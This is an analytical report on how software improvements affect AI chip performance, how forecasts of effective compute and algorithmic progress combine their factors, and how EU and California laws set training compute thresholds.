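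AI researchers have run parts of a crossed test. In an experiment that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for recognizing handwritten digits and added modern training methods while keeping the original amounts of data and computing. The error rate fell by more than half. A small Transformer he tried with the same data and computing performed poorly.

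## Do software gains last, and do they reach ordinary users?

System engineers and forecasters who track peak performance agree that chips get faster after release, but they disagree about how much this matters. If the gains on each chip shrink as it ages and start again with its successor, software raises the level of performance but not its long-run growth rate. If the gains appear only in carefully tuned benchmark entries, most customers never get them.

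Suppose each generation of chips has 2.5 times the peak speed of the last, and software doubles a chip's speed during its life. If every chip starts at the same utilization, the relative speeds of three successive generations are 1, 2.5 and 6.25 at launch, and 2, 5 and 12.5 at maturity. At either stage, speed grows 2.5-fold per generation, the same as peak speed. Multiplying the two factors to get fivefold growth would be wrong, because the software gain starts over with each chip. A customer who replaces a mature chip with a new one at first gets only 1.25 times the speed.

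If each new chip instead started at the utilization its predecessor had reached and then doubled its speed again, performance would grow fivefold per generation. That could last only a few generations, because utilization cannot pass 100%. The dispute is therefore about whether the gains taper and how much of the old chip's software work carries over to the new one.

### Gains over the life of a chip

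The A100 has the most complete record in training. NVIDIA compared the A100's per-chip results in MLPerf Training v2.0 (June 2022) with those in v1.1 (December 2021) and v0.7 (July 2020). Dividing the gain since v0.7 by the gain since v1.1 gives the gain between those two earlier rounds. The table converts the gains to yearly factors because the period from v0.7 to v1.1 lasted 16 months and the period from v1.1 to v2.0 lasted seven.

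| Training test on the A100 | Yearly gain, July 2020 to December 2021 | Yearly gain, December 2021 to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (language) | 1.77 | 1.49 |
| DLRM (recommendation) | 1.65 | 1.12 |
| Mask R-CNN (object detection) | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| ResNet-50 (image classification) | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| MiniGo (playing Go) | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Geometric mean | 1.44 | 1.20 |

Progress slowed on all five tests. The switch to faster memory came in the first period, which slightly exaggerates the slowdown. BERT's figure for the second period includes the gain from packing short texts together.

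The H100 followed a similar course. In its first six months in MLPerf Training, software made a single server up to 17% faster, according to NVIDIA. MLPerf then added a test based on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. Between June 2023 and June 2024, NVIDIA raised the speed of 512 H100 chips on this test by 27%, to 904 TFLOP/s per chip, or about 46% of the 8-bit peak. NVIDIA's *Peak Training* reports a total gain of 1.3-fold by November 2024, so the five months after June 2024 added about 2%, or at most 6% allowing for rounding.

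Some of the changes behind the 27% can happen only once. For example, NVIDIA's engineers gained 4% by redirecting power from the chip's cache to its arithmetic units, but once they have found the best split, shifting power can't add anything further.

The H100 gained much more on newer tests than on older ones. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, which entered MLPerf in November 2023, NVIDIA's H100 systems became up to 80% faster in seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* reports that the H100 gained up to 54% in inference in its first seven months. In the year to April 2025, well into the chip's life, its performance still rose up to 1.5-fold on Llama 2 70B, a test that joined the suite in 2024.

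NVIDIA also reports gains of 2.9-fold in the offline scenario and 3.8-fold in the server scenario on GPT-J, a small language model, since that test began in 2023. These figures cover the whole Hopper generation, including the later H200 with its faster memory, so hardware may account for part of the gains.

Software gains depend on the age of the model as well as the age of the chip, because engineers have to start tuning again whenever a new model needs new kernels. Gains shrink for a company that keeps one model for years but stay large for one that changes models every year. These repeated gains don't compound, because each new model starts with poorly tuned software.

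In IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia Conquers Latest AI Tests* (2024), NVIDIA's Dave Salvator said that software usually brings a gain of 2 to 2.5 times after a new architecture comes out. In training, that is closer to the best case than to the average. The A100's mean gain on the five tests over two years was 1.8 times, and the H100's on GPT-3 was 1.3 times.

Newer chips have shorter records of software gains. Lambda, a cloud company, entered NVIDIA's B200 in MLPerf Inference v5.1. Its *LLM performance up 15.4%* compares six results with those published one round earlier, and five improved, by 1.6% to 15.4%. On a GB300 rack, Lambda cut the time to train Llama 3.1 8B from 14.25 minutes in November 2025 to 11.59 in June 2026. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v6.0* attributes this 18.7% reduction in time, a 1.23-fold increase in speed, to software alone.

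The GB300's inference gains also seem to be shrinking. The gain was 2.77-fold in the April 2026 round, and NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports up to 1.6-fold for September.

### Where a new chip starts

In its first MLPerf training results, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its own first results. By then, software improvements had made the A100 2.5 times as fast as at launch, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA H100 is Again Impressive on MLPerf AI Test Benchmarks*. If both figures come from the same test, the H100 was about 2.7 times as fast as an A100 running the improved software.

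The H100's 16-bit peak is 3.2 times the A100's. If both chips trained in 16-bit, the H100 started at about 85% of the A100's mature utilization, so most of the earlier software work carried over. But the H100 can also calculate in 8 bits, which doubles its peak. Measured against that higher peak, it started at 42% of the A100's mature utilization, close to the 40% at which the A100 itself had started, which would mean the software work started over.

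Later chips give some support to the second reading. The H100 reached 46% of its 8-bit peak on GPT-3 in 2024, and the GB300 reached 33% on DeepSeek-V3 in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and GPT-3 is not. Still, if software gains had kept compounding across generations, utilization should have risen.

### A 110-fold gain in 26 days

The largest same-chip gain on record depended heavily on the starting point. On April 24, 2026, DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Its new form of attention compresses earlier parts of the text, so existing kernels did not fit it. On AMD's MI355X, the model initially ran on generic PyTorch code.

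SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a server with eight MI355X chips, using the serving program SGLang, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that throughput, including prompt tokens, rose from 20.4 tokens per second per chip on April 25 to 2,256 on May 21, a headline gain of 110.5-fold. The table shows the gain up to May 21 from other starting points in the same data.

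| Starting point | Tokens/s per chip at the start | Gain by May 21 |
|---|---|---|
| April 25, eight requests at once | 20.4 | 110.5 |
| April 25, highest throughput | 67.4 | 33.5 |
| May 2, at 10 tokens/s per user | 169 | 12.8 |
| May 2, highest throughput | 500 | 4.5 |
| May 10, at 10 tokens/s per user | 1,208 | 1.8 |
| May 10, highest throughput | 1,503 | 1.5 |

On April 25 each user received 2.4 tokens per second, which is slower than most people read. At about 98 billion FLOP per token, the chips were running at 0.04% of their 8-bit peak. No company could have sold a service at that speed, so the 110-fold gain mostly came from getting the model to work properly. The number format also changed, because 4-bit weights did not run on AMD's chips until about a week after the release.

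The gains slowed within weeks. At 10 tokens per second per user, throughput doubled about every two days at the start of May, every three days in the following week and every 13 days by the middle of the month.

NVIDIA's B200 ran the same model well from the first day. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that the B200's throughput at 50 tokens per second per user rose about 1.7-fold in six weeks. AMD's engineers did excellent work, but the difference between AMD's 110-fold gain and NVIDIA's 1.7-fold gain comes mainly from where each chip started. Ranking the two software stacks by rate of improvement would therefore put the weaker one first.

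The choice of settings can have a similar effect. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports a fivefold gain since the launch, from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per chip at roughly 50 tokens per second per user, but only the later run used multi-token prediction. When the runs on both dates used the same method, the gain was 2.1-fold without multi-token prediction (at 40 tokens per second per user) and 2.6-fold with it (at 80). Part of the progress also came from fixing errors, such as a one-line correction that raised the share of guessed tokens the model accepted from 0.57 to 0.70 in one run.

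### Do tuned results carry over?

In *Framing AI System Benchmarking as a Learning Task* (2025), Fursin and Altunay argue that the "heavily over-optimized results" of a few chip makers can seldom be repeated on a different model, software version or machine without extra work. They add that MLPerf covers about a dozen combinations of models and data, while the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts over a million models. Both work at FlexAI, a company that helps customers run AI models, and have taken part in MLPerf.

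Fursin and Altunay's remedy is FlexBench, a version of MLPerf's language-model test that lets a user swap in almost any model or data set and measures how it performs on vLLM, a widely used open serving program. They tried it in MLPerf Inference v5.0 with models outside the official list, on ordinary servers with H100 chips. However, they base their criticism on experience and do not measure how much speed a tuned entry loses when the model changes.

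SemiAnalysis tests public software for a similar reason. Shan and colleagues record each chip's speed with openly available programs and settings, even when these work badly, because they think this best reflects what a customer can deploy.

The DeepSeek V4 launch supports both complaints. NVIDIA used its own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, for many of its best MLPerf results, but the program could not run V4 Pro correctly at launch. One kernel was written for models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers, as earlier DeepSeek models did, while V4 Pro uses 7,168. NVIDIA's engineers removed the check that had raised the error, and for more than a week the program produced invalid text at its default settings, until SemiAnalysis supplied a fix. Customers who used vLLM or SGLang on NVIDIA chips did not have this problem. By June, TensorRT-LLM was the faster choice for large batches, so the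 benefit of NVIDIA's tuning arrived late.

AMD's gains also took time to reach the public. Reaching 2,256 tokens per second required a special version of SGLang. On May 22, SemiAnalysis expected the standard version to run the model about ten times slower until developers added the improvements to it.

Some software gains are limited by design to a narrow set of uses. TileRT, an open-source program, compiles a whole model into one kernel that stays on the chip, which removes the delays between kernels. In tests reported in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), eight B200 chips running GLM-5 with TileRT generated 340 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 114 for the best conventional result in the same number format. But TileRT serves only one request at a time on each server, and it supports few models because engineers must rebuild much of the program for each new design.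 Two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Z.ai, still use it for premium services, so customers of those services get the extra speed.

### Lambda's 9% and Nebius's 2.77-fold gain

A customer who updates only the software on a machine may gain far less than the headline figures suggest. In MLPerf Inference v6.0, Lambda reported up to 9% more throughput on Llama 3.1 8B over six months from newer NVIDIA software on an eight-chip B200 server. Over the same period, Nebius achieved a 2.77-fold gain on DeepSeek-R1 with GB300.

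The two results do not isolate the effect of expert tuning. Llama 3.1 8B fits on a single chip, so Lambda's server had no traffic between chips to speed up. The B200 had also been in MLPerf longer than the GB300. Lambda measured its 9% against an entry by the server maker Lenovo, so the figure includes any difference in skill between the two companies.

Nebius is hardly an ordinary user. Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* attributes its results partly to joint engineering with NVIDIA. A customer without that help would probably gain less on the same model, but nobody has published the comparison.

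Companies that run the same recipe on the same model get nearly the same speed. On Llama 3.1 8B in MLPerf Training v6.0, Lambda and four other submitters with one GB300 rack each finished within 2.5% of one another, between 11.59 and 11.87 minutes. NAND Research's *MLPerf Inference 6.0* reports that nine AMD partners came within 4% of AMD's own results. Its author, an analyst who discloses work for technology companies, takes partner results as proof that benchmark performance is reproducible outside a vendor's laboratory. The results do show that, but they provide little evidence about performance on other models, which is what Fursin and Altunay complain about.

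The gap between the best and typical entries also widened for a time. On Llama 2 70B, the best score rose 3.3-fold in the year to April 2025 while the median doubled, according to AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025). New chips account for part of both increases, so the wider gap is only weak evidence that software gains reach most submitters late.

### Better specifications, slower chip

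A chip with better specifications can lose to a weaker one if its software is slow to arrive. The clearest case is the MI355X against the B200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. On May 22, 2026, SemiAnalysis ran the model on both chips in eight-chip servers, with the same 4-bit format, serving program and request lengths.

| Specification | MI355X relative to B200 |
|---|---|
| Peak, 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit | 1.12 |
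| Memory capacity | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 |
| Bandwidth of links between chips | 0.64 |
| Measured throughput at 15–30 tokens/s per user | About 0.2 to 0.25 |

SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to software and calls the MI355X's slower links a smaller factor on a single server. Links that are about a third slower cannot by themselves explain a fourfold or fivefold gap.

The gap narrowed over the summer. In August, SemiAnalysis compared the chips on AgentX, which replays real coding sessions with a median prompt of 88,000 tokens. *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that before August 21, the MI355X with SGLang matched the B200 with vLLM on performance per dollar, but improvements to vLLM then put the B200 ahead. The B200 with SGLang had been ahead all along, so the ranking depended on both the date and the serving program.

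With AMD's own serving program, ATOM, the MI355X responded faster than the B200 did with vLLM. SemiAnalysis gives this result little weight because most AI laboratories do not want to run ATOM in production.

In a milder example from training, AMD's MI325X only matched NVIDIA's H200 in the June 2025 round that IEEE Spectrum covered, although it has about 1.3 times the H200's peak 16-bit computing speed and 1.25 times its memory bandwidth.

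Shan and colleagues found that the software for Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip ran DeepSeek V4 properly on the day the model was released, as did NVIDIA's software but not AMD's. DeepSeek had designed the model partly for Huawei's chips and used them to serve some of its own customers from the start. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis was still preparing to compare the chip's speed with that of the H200 and B200 under identical conditions, so the evidence shows only that Huawei's software worked.

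### MLCommons' defence and the missing evidence

MLCommons answers such complaints by pointing to its procedure. Its announcement of MLPerf Training v5.1, carried in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), calls the suite open-source, peer-reviewed and "a level playing field". NVIDIA also publishes instructions for repeating its inference results.

Publication spreads improvements. The text-packing method that sped up NVIDIA's BERT training in 2022 resembled one that another submitter had used in the previous round. After the DeepSeek V4 launch, developers merged most of the optimizations for that model into the public versions of vLLM and SGLang. However, peer reviewers check whether an entry obeyed the rules for its own model, which cannot show that the same software would run a different model equally well.

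To find out whether the gains last, testers would have to follow several generations of chips from launch to retirement, on the same models and at the same speed per user. The historical charts on SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* already track throughput at a fixed speed per user, but only since October 2025. If successive chips reach the same utilization at the same age, software affects the level of performance but not its growth from one generation to the next. If utilization at a given age keeps rising with each generation, software also adds to growth, until utilization nears its ceiling.

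An independent tester could check whether the gains transfer by running the software from an MLPerf round, at default settings, on models the vendor had not prepared for. Dividing each speed by the tuned result, after adjusting for model size, would quantify Fursin and Altunay's charge. FlexBench already makes it easy to swap models.

Records from working clusters would be even stronger evidence. If NVIDIA repeated its internal review of utilization each year on the same chips, the results would show how much of the benchmark gain reaches everyday work.

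## How should forecasts combine the factors?

If gains from the software stack start over with every new chip, forecasters of long-run growth can leave them out. Most do, though few explain why. They project how much computing power developers will buy, adjust it for better algorithms, and estimate what AI systems could do with the result.

### The effective-compute equation

Effective compute is the number of FLOP used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a developer trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods that need a ninth of the FLOP that methods from two years earlier needed. The effective compute is then 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the older units. Written out in full,

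effective compute = D × H × u × A

D is the money spent on computing, H is the peak FLOP that a dollar buys, u is the utilization, and A is the algorithmic efficiency relative to the reference date. The yearly growth factors of the four terms multiply. Forecasters usually leave out u. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older forecasting tool, spending and hardware price-performance determine "physical FLOP", which algorithmic progress converts into "effective FLOP".

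The last step is to map effective compute to capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by the time horizon from the evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimate that the horizon grows with the 0.454 power of effective compute, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

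Whitfill and colleagues tested the shape of this relationship on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose models share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with a shared R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for models with a poor balance of size and data. They don't consider the result decisive, since it comes from only two families and the curve flattens somewhat for the largest models.

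The right value of A depends on what is being forecast. Distillation lets a small developer reproduce an existing capability with far fewer FLOP, so a forecast of how soon others catch up should include this gain. But Epoch AI points out that a developer who has never trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can't use distillation to reach a new capability with that much compute. A forecast of the most advanced models should therefore leave out most of the gain.

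### The inputs of three recent forecasts

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2- to 6-fold. Multiplying the two gives 10- to 30-fold annual growth in effective compute, which compounds to between 10,000-fold and 810,000-fold over four years.

Some of the report's projections for 2030 do not match these rates. Bengio and colleagues give a 125-fold rise in training compute by 2030 in one place and a 3,000-fold rise in another, which are three and five years of growth at 5 times a year. They also write that if algorithms keep improving at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. At 6 times a year, four years of improvement would reduce the compute needed about 1,300-fold.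 A 10- to 100-fold reduction fits improvement of roughly 2 to 3 times a year, near the bottom of their range.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. They get 11.25, which they round down to 10. The best-known estimate for algorithms is that required compute halves every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. Using 2.7 instead of 3 gives 10.1, so their rounding roughly offsets their slightly high factor for algorithms.

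In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) holds computing power fixed and asks how fast AI could improve through software alone. The answer depends heavily on efficiency progress, which Tadepalli estimates by averaging four published results on a logarithmic scale.

| What the estimate measures | Growth a year | Weight | Includes the software stack? |
|---|---|---|---|
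| Price of a fixed GPQA-Diamond score, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| FLOP to a fixed loss, language models | 2.7 | 1/6 | No |
| FLOP to a fixed accuracy, image classifiers | 2.5 | 1/6 | No |
| Design changes that help equally at every scale | 1.09 | 1/6 | No |
| Weighted average | 2.5 | 1 | Partly |

Unlike the others, the last estimate in the list leaves out the shift to the Transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data, because the value of both grows with training compute. Without this estimate, the average rises to about 3.0. Including it makes sense only if the forecast assumes that training compute stops growing, since gains that depend on scale would then stop too.

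### Where the software stack enters

Genewein and colleagues leave the software stack out of their training forecast, which amounts to assuming constant utilization. The omission is minor. If utilization rises by a factor of 1.1 a year, as Epoch AI's incomplete data suggest, effective compute after three years is a third higher than the forecast. Over the same period, algorithmic gains of 3 times a year multiply effective compute by 27.

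For inference, the software stack matters more and enters the forecast differently. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least 4-fold a year even if spending stopped growing. They combine a 1.5-fold yearly gain from hardware with a 3-fold gain from inference algorithms. The 3-fold figure comes from *The Price of Progress* and is what remains after accounting for hardware, so it includes faster serving software. Genewein and colleagues also list serving optimizations among the reasons why actual prices have fallen faster, by 5 to 13 times a year. Part of the stack's gain is therefore already in the 4-fold figure, and adding InferenceX speed-ups on top would count it twice.

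Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could change the economy, has the clearest published equations. The cost of one effective FLOP per year is

1 / (H × S)

Here H is the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides and S is software efficiency, the number of effective FLOP that each actual FLOP is worth. Both improve through research:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

R is spending on software research, and θ sets how productive that spending is. The exponent λ sets how much extra spending helps, and a positive φ means ideas get harder to find as software improves. Hardware follows the same equation with its own constants. Better hardware only affects chips bought afterwards, while better software also speeds up chips already installed.

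Because of this difference, software stack gains would fit best in S, since new kernels also speed up existing chips. But the studies that *GATE* cites for the growth of S are based on FLOP counts, so their estimates don't include stack gains. The hardware term starts from an H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $30,000. Using the peak overstates how much compute exists today, since a buyer at 40% utilization would get less than half that speed, but it doesn't change the growth rate of compute unless utilization changes too.

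*GATE* also includes a second way for more efficient inference to raise capability, because running a model for longer on each task can partly replace a larger training run. Within a few orders of magnitude, ten to a hundred times as much inference compute is equivalent to about ten times as much training compute. By this rule, software that makes inference 2.77 times as fast, as on GB300 with DeepSeek-R1, could be equivalent to 1.7 to 2.8 times as much training compute if developers used the whole speedup for longer runs. A forecast that tracks only training compute misses this effect.

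Whitfill and colleagues indirectly count gains from the software stack as hardware gains. They estimate OpenAI's FLOP from its spending, which requires a guess at utilization, and assume that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Any past gain in utilization that their guess captures becomes part of the hardware trend.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the stack a term of its own. Lu splits efficiency, measured as useful work per joule, into four factors:

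- silicon, for better chips and memory
- numerical, for shorter number formats
- architectural, for designs such as mixture-of-experts models that reduce the physical cost of a given amount of work
- systems, for kernels, communication, scheduling and utilization

Lu warns that if forecasters include these gains in the definition of compute, the baseline shifts and the gains no longer show up as efficiency. The four factors can be separated only approximately because they interact. Forecasters would also have to avoid combining Lu's architectural factor with a FLOP-based estimate of A, which already includes the arithmetic that mixture-of-experts models save.

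Hardware can also be counted twice. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, lists growth of 2.5 times a year in the total computing power of AI chips sold. Genewein and colleagues use the same number for growth in spending. Computing power sold already reflects better chips, so a forecaster who mistook its growth rate for that of spending and multiplied by 1.5 a year for hardware would get a total 1.5 times too high after one year and 3.4 times too high after three.

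The simplest safeguard is to keep u as a separate term, even if its growth factor is 1. H should then be peak performance per dollar in a fixed number format, and A should come from FLOP counts, not prices or costs. If A is estimated from prices, the forecaster has to drop u, because A already includes the effect of the stack.

### How much the algorithm term matters

Estimates of A differ far more than estimates of the other terms. If algorithms improve 3x a year, they multiply effective compute by 27 over three years. At 1.3x a year, Byrnes's figure for learning algorithms, they multiply it by 2.2. Two forecasters who agreed on everything else would have forecasts of effective compute that differ by a factor of 12.3 after three years. The table shows how long other kinds of growth would take to make up that difference.

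| Source of growth | Factor a year | Years to grow 12.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, Epoch AI's older trend | 1.3 | 9.6 |
| Performance per dollar, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.41 | 7.3 |
| Performance per dollar, Epoch AI for 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 6.3 |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Training compute of the largest models | 5 | 1.6 |

Over three years, estimates of algorithmic progress diverge by a factor of 12.3, which hardware progress would take six to ten years to match. A developer could also make up the difference by spending more on a larger training run. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of the largest current runs at about $500 million, so a run 12.3 times as large would cost about $6 billion at today's prices.

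The gap looks smaller when measured in capability. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 12.3 times the effective compute gives a time horizon 3.1 times as long. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so a factor of 3.1 is just under a year of progress at that pace. In METR's newer data, which Tadepalli uses, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which reduces the gap to about seven months. These conversions assume that the historical relationship between compute and horizon will hold for much longer tasks.

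About half of the gap comes from a difference in definitions. Most estimates near 3 include better training data, and some include the software stack, while Byrnes's 1.3 includes neither. Byrnes's nanochat factors of 8 for data and 2.5 for the stack, spread over seven years, come to about 1.35 and 1.14 a year.

| Included in the estimate | Factor a year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms only | 1.3 | 2.2 |
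| Learning algorithms and data | 1.75 | 5.4 |
| Learning algorithms, data and software stack | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| Common estimate | 3 | 27 |

With everything included, the two forecasters would differ by a factor of 3.4 instead of 12.3. A factor of 3.4 is still three years of hardware progress at Epoch AI's recent rate. Byrnes's factors are guesses, so the split is rough, but it shows that a forecaster who sets A to 1.3 must account for data elsewhere.

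Estimates of software's share are also easier to compare when they count the same sources of progress. With training compute growing fivefold a year, Bengio and colleagues' range for algorithms implies that algorithms supply 30% to 53% of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists shares of 35% from Epoch AI's website and about 50% from an informal estimate by Anson Ho, both within that range.

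### What happens if spending slows

All these forecasts multiply trends from a period in which spending, chips and algorithms improved together. If spending on computing stops growing, the forecasts depend on whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

Bengio and colleagues write that if AI companies cut their investments, capability gains would depend more heavily on algorithmic progress. This assumes that algorithmic progress would continue despite the cuts. But they also note that research and development takes up most of AI companies' compute spending. A cut in investment would probably reduce compute spending on research and development too.

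Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as the result of experiments. The rate of improvement depends on the compute available for experiments and on two exponents, where λ measures how much additional compute helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon. If compute stops growing, algorithms still improve, but more and more slowly.

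The inputs from Genewein and colleagues show how large the difference is. In this example, spending stays flat while chips keep improving by a factor of 1.5 a year. "Proportional" means that algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, on a logarithmic scale.

| Scenario | Compute, factor a year | Algorithms, factor a year | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
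| Trends continue | 3.75 | 3 | 1,400-fold |
| Flat spending, algorithms independent | 1.5 | 3 | 91-fold |
| Flat spending, algorithms proportional | 1.5 | 1.4 | 9-fold |

The forecast result of a spending freeze changes by a factor of ten depending on how the forecast relates algorithms to compute. That is nearly as large as the 12-fold gap caused by disagreement about the rate of algorithmic progress.

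Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay would grow to seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the progress towards it falls in the period of slower growth.

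Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If the number of researchers keeps growing while compute growth halves, the growth rate of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Developers could also soften a slowdown by moving compute from training runs to experiments. The main version of the model rules this out by assuming that the two grow together.

Scale dependence would produce a similar slowdown even if research were unaffected. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold rise in training FLOP, so if compute grows 5 times a year, the lead widens by a factor of 1.9 a year without any new invention. If compute growth falls to 2 times a year, the lead widens by a factor of only 1.3. A forecaster who kept the old factor of 1.9 would project that effective compute grows 3.7 times a year instead of the correct 2.6.

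### Can software carry progress alone?

Two models each leave out the research input that the other relies on. The main model of Whitfill and colleagues assumes that experiment compute is the only research input, so software cannot accelerate by itself. They call this assumption contestable. Tadepalli's model includes research done by humans and AI systems, but Tadepalli acknowledges that experiment compute "appears nowhere in the model".

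Tadepalli asks whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips or staff, which researchers call a software-driven intelligence explosion. One condition is that each doubling of cumulative research effort must at least double efficiency, because otherwise each round of progress takes more research effort than it adds. Tadepalli tests this by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, by the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories, 0.86. The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. A separate condition, on the range of research tasks that AI can do, is met more easily, at 3.45.

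Across 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs, both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Small changes in the inputs move the central estimate across the threshold. The ratio rises from 1.07 to 1.36 using only the price-based estimate, and falls to 0.10 using only the gains that don't depend on scale. Tadepalli also gives an alternative denominator that counts experiment compute as a research input, with a growth rate of 1.15. Dividing 0.92 by that gives 0.8, which is below the threshold.

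The best argument that algorithmic progress depends on compute is that researchers have to test ideas at full scale. Ho's article for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on improvements that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some ideas, such as training models to reason, would probably have been of little benefit to models as small as GPT-2. If progress requires large experiments, a laboratory whose compute stays flat will soon run out of ideas it can test.

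The argument for independence rests on the fact that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that researchers could therefore run more and more experiments on the same hardware. There is some evidence of progress without growing compute. On a fixed eight-chip machine, entrants in the nanoGPT speedrun cut the FLOP needed by a factor of about 1.6 a year, although they could borrow ideas from laboratories whose budgets were growing. Ho observes that the capabilities of leading models rose over the year before his article without much growth in training compute, and he credits better data. Total research compute may still have grown that year, which would weaken this as evidence for independence.

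The time horizon has grown about one and a half times as fast since 2023 as over the whole period since 2019. If it were strictly proportional to compute, compute growth would have had to speed up by about the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues derived proportionality from a period in which they treated both growth rates as constant, so the faster recent trend also casts doubt on their starting assumption.

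Direct estimates differ on whether researchers can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can easily replace the other and 0 when the two are needed in fixed proportions. Tadepalli cites work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu that estimates it at 2.58 counting all research compute and at about zero counting only experiments at the scale of the largest models. Progress could continue through software improvements alone in the first case but not in the second.

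The clearest test of the two views would be an industry-wide slowdown in the growth of research compute. A slowdown at one company would be less informative because its researchers could copy ideas from competitors that were still expanding. If the logarithmic growth rate of research compute halved, the FLOP needed for a fixed score would halve every 17 months under the proportional view, but still every 8.4 months under the independent view.

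Current measurements could barely distinguish these. The 8.4-month estimate uses eleven years of data, yet its 95% confidence interval extends to 14.3 months. A year or two of slower spending would not settle the question unless developers published the training FLOP and the research compute behind each model.

Ho suggests experiments that could be run without waiting for a slowdown, such as repeating the tests of individual innovations at much larger scales and observing what happens when researchers are short of compute. To study a shortage, a laboratory could give comparable teams different compute budgets for several months and measure how much each team reduces the FLOP needed to reach the same loss. If a team with a quarter of the compute found nearly as many improvements, and these still worked in a full-size training run, forecasters could treat algorithmic progress as largely independent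 of spending.

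## What should legal thresholds count?

Legislators usually need one number that a company can check itself against, while a forecaster can treat spending, chips, software and algorithms as separate terms in an equation. Current laws use two different numbers. AI safety laws set a training compute threshold, and a developer that uses more FLOP than this to train a model takes on extra duties. US export rules limit the peak FLOP/s of the chips that companies may sell to certain countries. A training threshold measures an amount of work and an export limit measures a speed, so software, algorithms and memory affect them differently.

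### Laws that count training FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The provider must then assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public safety, and secure the model against theft. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this threshold.

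Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold. They may know this before training starts, because developers reserve their chips in advance. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California set its threshold ten times as high. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law, which covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by training with integer arithmetic. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law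 has been in effect since January 2026.

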